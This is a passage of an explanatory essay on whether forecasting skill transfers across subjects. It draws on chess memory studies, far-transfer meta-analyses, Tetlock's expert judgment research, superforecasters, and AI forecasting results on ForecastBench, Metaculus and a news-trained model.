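| Cara | 100% | 0% | No | 0.20 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Ben is off by 0.2 on eight days and by 0.8 on two, so his score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. The original version also adds the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles the score.

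If a forecaster gives the same probability q to a set of events, and a fraction p of them happen, the score for that set is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term measures poor calibration. The second shrinks only if the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, a skill called *discrimination*. Cara discriminates as well as Ben but scores 0.04 worse because she is overconfident. A general lesson about overconfidence could correct that in any subject. But Ann needs to know something about the weather to match Ben.

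Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Anyone can get a nearly perfect score by forecasting whether it will rain in a desert, so researchers usually compare people who answered the same questions.

### Chess masters and random boards

The best-known evidence that expertise is narrow is a 1973 memory experiment by the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon. They showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner.

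The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon noticed that players put pieces back in quick bursts separated by pauses, and that the pieces in a burst were usually related, for instance because one defended another. They concluded that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Later studies found that strong players do have a small advantage with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar groups occur by chance.

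Sala and Gobet (2017) write in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that expert chess players know tens of thousands of chunks, or familiar patterns of pieces. This knowledge helps a master see what is likely to happen next on a chessboard, but it's of little use anywhere else.

### Lessons in chess, music and memory

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of general mental ability. Chess might have improved their minds, or able people might be more likely to take it up. To find out which, Sala and Gobet combined the results of experiments in which children and young adolescents were trained in chess, music or working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time). They looked for far transfer, meaning gains in unrelated skills such as mathematics, reading or general reasoning.

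The results depended heavily on the comparison group. Some experiments compared the trained children with children who did nothing new, and others with children who took up a different new activity. The second comparison is fairer because any new activity can raise motivation and expectations. The table gives the gains in standard deviations.

| Training | Compared with no new activity | Compared with another new activity |
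|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Chess | 0.34 (all studies) | 0.10 (one study) |

Under the weaker comparison, music lessons raised scores by almost four points on a scale like IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points. Under the stronger comparison, the gain was less than half a point. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations under either comparison. Near transfer is therefore real, but far transfer seems to be very small or absent.

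Music may be an exception. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalyzed the data from a later review by Sala and Gobet. They report that the review had left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the comparison groups. After they corrected this, music training had a significant effect. They agree that far transfer is rare, and cite a review of reviews that found none from cognitive training.

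These studies are strong evidence that practicing one demanding activity doesn't strengthen a general procedure that improves everything else. They are weaker evidence that no such procedure exists, since chess lessons could draw on a child's general ability to learn without improving it. The lessons also didn't teach children how to make predictions.

### Professionals who learn the outcome

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers among the professionals who are very well calibrated at work. Studies have found poor predictions by parole officers, judges and investment managers. The usual explanation is that experts need clear feedback and many chances to learn from it. A meteorologist finds out the next day whether it rained, while a parole officer may wait years for an outcome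 and never learns what a prisoner who stayed in prison would have done.

This pattern suggests that good calibration comes from practice in a particular job, but it doesn't show that the skill is limited to that job. A bookmaker who is well calibrated about horse races might also be well calibrated about elections.

Training experiments test transfer more directly. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1980 experiment in which people received 45 minutes of instruction in calibration, then completed 22 hour-long test sessions. Another study used six two-hour sessions. Both reduced overconfidence, but the benefits faded and transferred to other tasks only to a limited extent. Perhaps the participants had learned how hard one kind of question was, or didn't recognize that the lesson applied elsewhere.

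### Specialists outside their specialty

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most of the experts had doctorates, and on average they had worked in their fields for 12 years. Tetlock usually gave them three possible outcomes, such as a governing party becoming stronger, becoming weaker or staying about the same, and asked how likely each one was (Collins, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*).

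The experts did only slightly better than they would have by giving each outcome a probability of one third. They did about as well outside their fields as within them, so years of specialized study had added little to their accuracy. But according to CXO Advisory's summary of the book, people who forecast better than others in their own field also did so outside it.

Tetlock found that the best predictor of accuracy was a style of thinking. He called people who apply one big idea to everything hedgehogs and people who combine many smaller ideas foxes, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes were more accurate, partly because they changed their minds more when events surprised them. On average, they revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. At these rates, if a surprise should lower someone's confidence from 80% to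 50%, a fox would end up at about 62% and a hedgehog at about 74%.

These results seem to favor the general-procedure view, but another possible explanation is that the questions were so hard that nobody's knowledge could help. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock left out easy questions, on which experts would have looked much better. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because simple formulas that extended recent trends beat the experts, which shows that the events were partly predictable and that the experts failed to predict them as well as they could have.

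The experts working outside their fields were also well-informed professionals. They did far better than undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, so background knowledge may have helped, but only up to a point. The students may also have been less skilled or less motivated.

The foxes lost their advantage when Tetlock split a question into detailed scenarios. He asked some experts whether Quebec would leave Canada, then divided the possibilities into scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 across all the experts and 2.09 among the foxes. After the foxes adjusted their probabilities to total 1, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Openness to many possibilities helped them with ordinary questions but made them overestimate the probability of vivid scenarios.

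### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The team did so well that after two years the sponsor stopped funding the other four teams.

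In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, the winning team attributed its success to training, teamwork and putting the best forecasters together. The training is the best evidence of a skill that people can learn and use across subjects, because the researchers randomly assigned people to it. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe the training in *Developing expert political judgment*. It took less than an hour and taught forecasters to start from a *base rate* (how often similar events have happened), revise their estimates in proportion to new evidence, average several estimates and watch for common biases.

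Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones, enough to turn a score of 0.20 into one between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain is modest, but large for an hour of training, and it lasted for a tournament season of about nine months. The lessons also covered political subjects, such as how institutions work, but only from the third year, so that material can't explain the gains in the first two years.

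Moore and colleagues examined almost half a million forecasts by 2,860 people. Overall, the forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points. Training and teamwork together reduced this gap to one point. The earlier calibration experiments found little transfer, perhaps because they mostly gave people practice at one task instead of rules to use on different questions.

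Each year the researchers gave the top 2% of forecasters the title "superforecaster" and put them in elite teams. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, they stayed highly accurate for two years running, on hundreds of questions about many topics. If they had merely been lucky, most should have fallen back toward the average the following year. Their accuracy probably reflects the elite teams as well as individual skill, since members of those teams shared more information and reviewed their mistakes more thoroughly than members of ordinary teams.

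General ability and effort also explain part of the superforecasters' success. The 743 participants in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) were already above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Superforecasters scored higher than other forecasters on tests of reasoning and knowledge, attempted more questions, and updated their forecasts more often. These results don't show how much of their advantage would remain over equally clever and hardworking people.

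### Superforecasters on other tasks

Mellers and colleagues tested whether superforecasters were also better at tasks unlike forecasting. In one task, participants judged what probability a phrase such as "likely" or "almost impossible" conveyed in sentences about different events. Other tasks tested reasoning with probabilities, as in this well-known problem. One percent of women having a routine scan have breast cancer. The scan is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. What is the chance that a woman with a positive scan has cancer?

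Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive, while about 950 of the other 9,900 also test positive. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 80/1,030, or about 7.8%, but many people give an answer close to 80%. The same reasoning applies to a smoke alarm that often goes off by mistake.

On each measure, superforecasters matched or outperformed ordinary forecasters and university students. This suggests that good judgment is partly one skill. But the students were much younger and less educated, and the ordinary forecasters had received no training in probability. Some of the superforecasters' advantage may therefore have come from training in the kind of reasoning the tests required.

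### Generalists and domain experts

The superforecasters included pharmacists, lawyers, a photographer and people from many other occupations, and none of them could have been an expert on every topic in the tournament. Even so, a study cited by Mellers and colleagues found that they were about 30% more accurate, measured by Brier scores, than US intelligence analysts on the same questions.

A later contest gave experts a better chance to use their knowledge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

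The specialists and superforecasters tied, whereas the specialists should have won if forecasting depended mostly on specialized knowledge. But a tie on 38 questions can't rule out a moderate advantage for either group. The tournament also rewarded persuasive arguments, so the superforecasters could learn from the specialists before making their final forecasts.

### Forecasting with borrowed knowledge

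Nearly all of these contests let people look things up. A forecaster who has never studied Sudan can read a dozen articles about it, check how long similar ceasefires have lasted and see what other forecasters think. A high score then reflects both the forecaster's method and knowledge that other people collected. The Good Judgment Project's training taught people to find the right information and encouraged them to choose questions on which they had an advantage.

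This means the generalist relies on experts more than one would guess from the scores. Someone had to count the ceasefires, and the forecaster had to understand which ones were similar. This reliance doesn't count directly against the general-procedure view, which allows a system to look up the facts it needs.

To measure the procedure by itself, researchers could give specialists and generalists the same file of facts about an unfamiliar country and let them read nothing else. The specialists might still do better because they would know which facts mattered. Researchers could also measure how much a forecaster adds to an existing forecast, such as the price on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 70 cents, traders as a group think the event has about a 70% chance.

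In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) applied this second test to ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI systems with people. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price with each of these questions. By August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than they would have by copying the price. None had done better by more than chance could explain. The two that came closest were an AI system from the company Cassi and the median superforecaster.

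This is a very demanding standard, because a market price already combines the knowledge of many people. But someone could get an excellent score on market questions by copying the price, without any ability to model the world. Good scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence of a general skill unless they are better than the forecaster could have achieved by copying.

### AI forecasters in 2026

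*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. Superforecasters were ahead of every model when *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the benchmark. They were still ahead as recently as October 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model.

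By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts and grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. The institute therefore has to estimate how those people would have done on later questions, and it agrees that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

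Live contests avoid that problem. In the bot tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots competes with a team of professional forecasters on new questions. The table gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A negative number means the professionals scored higher.

| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
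|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still individually finished ahead of every bot in the summer. In late August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

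These systems use much the same procedure for every subject. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is irrelevant or out of date, and combines forecasts from several models. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes such a system as an ordinary leading model that a program guides through a long research process. The program can be short and general, but the model has learned an enormous amount about the world.

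### How scores vary by subject

ForecastBench divides its questions by source. "Dataset" questions come from regularly updated figures on armed conflicts, economies, share prices and Wikipedia pages. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May 2026, and by July, 17 submissions were ahead of them in a preliminary ranking. Market questions are more often about unusual, one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first named AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on these questions, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

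The institute's explanation is that dataset questions suit language models because they depend on looking up figures and calculating base rates. If so, the statistical form of a question may matter more than its subject. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that ForecastBench includes questions about the ratings of chess professionals. A system can answer one by checking how much ratings usually change in a month, without being able to play chess. It can use the same method for food prices or visits to a Wikipedia page, so success with all three shows that trend-based forecasting transfers widely, but not that the system understands chess, agriculture and the internet equally well.

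### Training a model on the news

A model's scores in several subjects can't show whether skill learned in one carried over to another, because the model may have learned each one separately. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled test in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They used language models to turn news articles into about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give an answer and the probability that it was right.

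If q is that probability, the model scored

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

At 60% confidence, for example, the model gained 0.84 points if it was right and lost 0.36 if it was wrong. The researchers also gave it an extra point for each right answer, because otherwise it often answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence instead of making a useful guess. After training, it matched much larger models on 302 questions from news outlets that had not supplied its training questions.

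The model's calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting the news: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). The model could not look anything up during the tests, and practice at forecasting the news is unlikely to have taught it much chemistry. This is good evidence that calibration can transfer between unrelated subjects.

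However, the model may have learned only to lower its confidence. Suppose it used to be 90% confident in answers that were right 60% of the time, whatever the subject. Its Brier score would be (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.33. Lowering its confidence to 60% would improve the score to 0.24 in every subject, even if the model became no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. This habit would be useful, but it would be only a small part of a general modeling procedure.

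Other results suggest forecasting skill can be tied to the form of a question. In a smaller experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained models on either open questions or yes-or-no questions and tested them on both. On open questions, the original model scored −0.009. Training on 20,000 open questions raised this to 0.086, while 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training only on open questions didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A mixture of both worked best overall. The yes-or-no questions came from a prediction market and the open ones from *Forbes* articles, so differences in subject may also have affected the results.

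The fully trained model did not apply the rules of probability evenly either. The researchers checked whether its forecasts about related events were consistent with each other. Inconsistencies that a gambler could exploit for a sure profit fell by 15% on average in their detailed results, although the main text gives a larger improvement. They fell by 75% for pairs of forecasts involving "and", but rose by 46% for an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 1. A model that had learned a single way of reasoning about uncertainty should have improved on both.

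### What carries over and what has to be learned again

The habit of starting from a base rate transfers well, but choosing the right rate takes knowledge of the subject. In the early 2010s, many forecasters estimated the chance that Greece would stop using the euro. They could have looked at how often currency unions break up, how often countries in default change their currency, or how often governments do something most of their voters oppose. These rates might differ greatly. As Moore and colleagues point out, it helped to understand Greek national identity and whether a return to the drachma was politically possible.

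Updating a forecast also takes both general skill and knowledge of the subject. People can learn to change their minds by sensible amounts in any subject, but to apply Bayes' rule they need an estimate of how strong the evidence is. A Greek finance minister's resignation might double the odds that Greece leaves the euro or leave them unchanged, and only knowledge of Greek politics can help a forecaster decide which.

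The evidence for transfer is strongest for calibration, and it comes from both the short training course and the model that practiced on news. Discrimination transfers much less. A person can learn in an hour to be less sure about everything, but not to recognize a strong chess position or a failing bank. Generalists can partly compensate by reading specialists' work, if specialists have already studied something close to the question.

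Conditional forecasts may reveal more about this limit. Alexander gives the example of how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A base rate for crashes is easy to find, but estimating the election's effect requires a model of how governments affect markets. Researchers don't yet know how well AI forecasters do on such questions, and they can't score the answers in the usual way because only one party will win.
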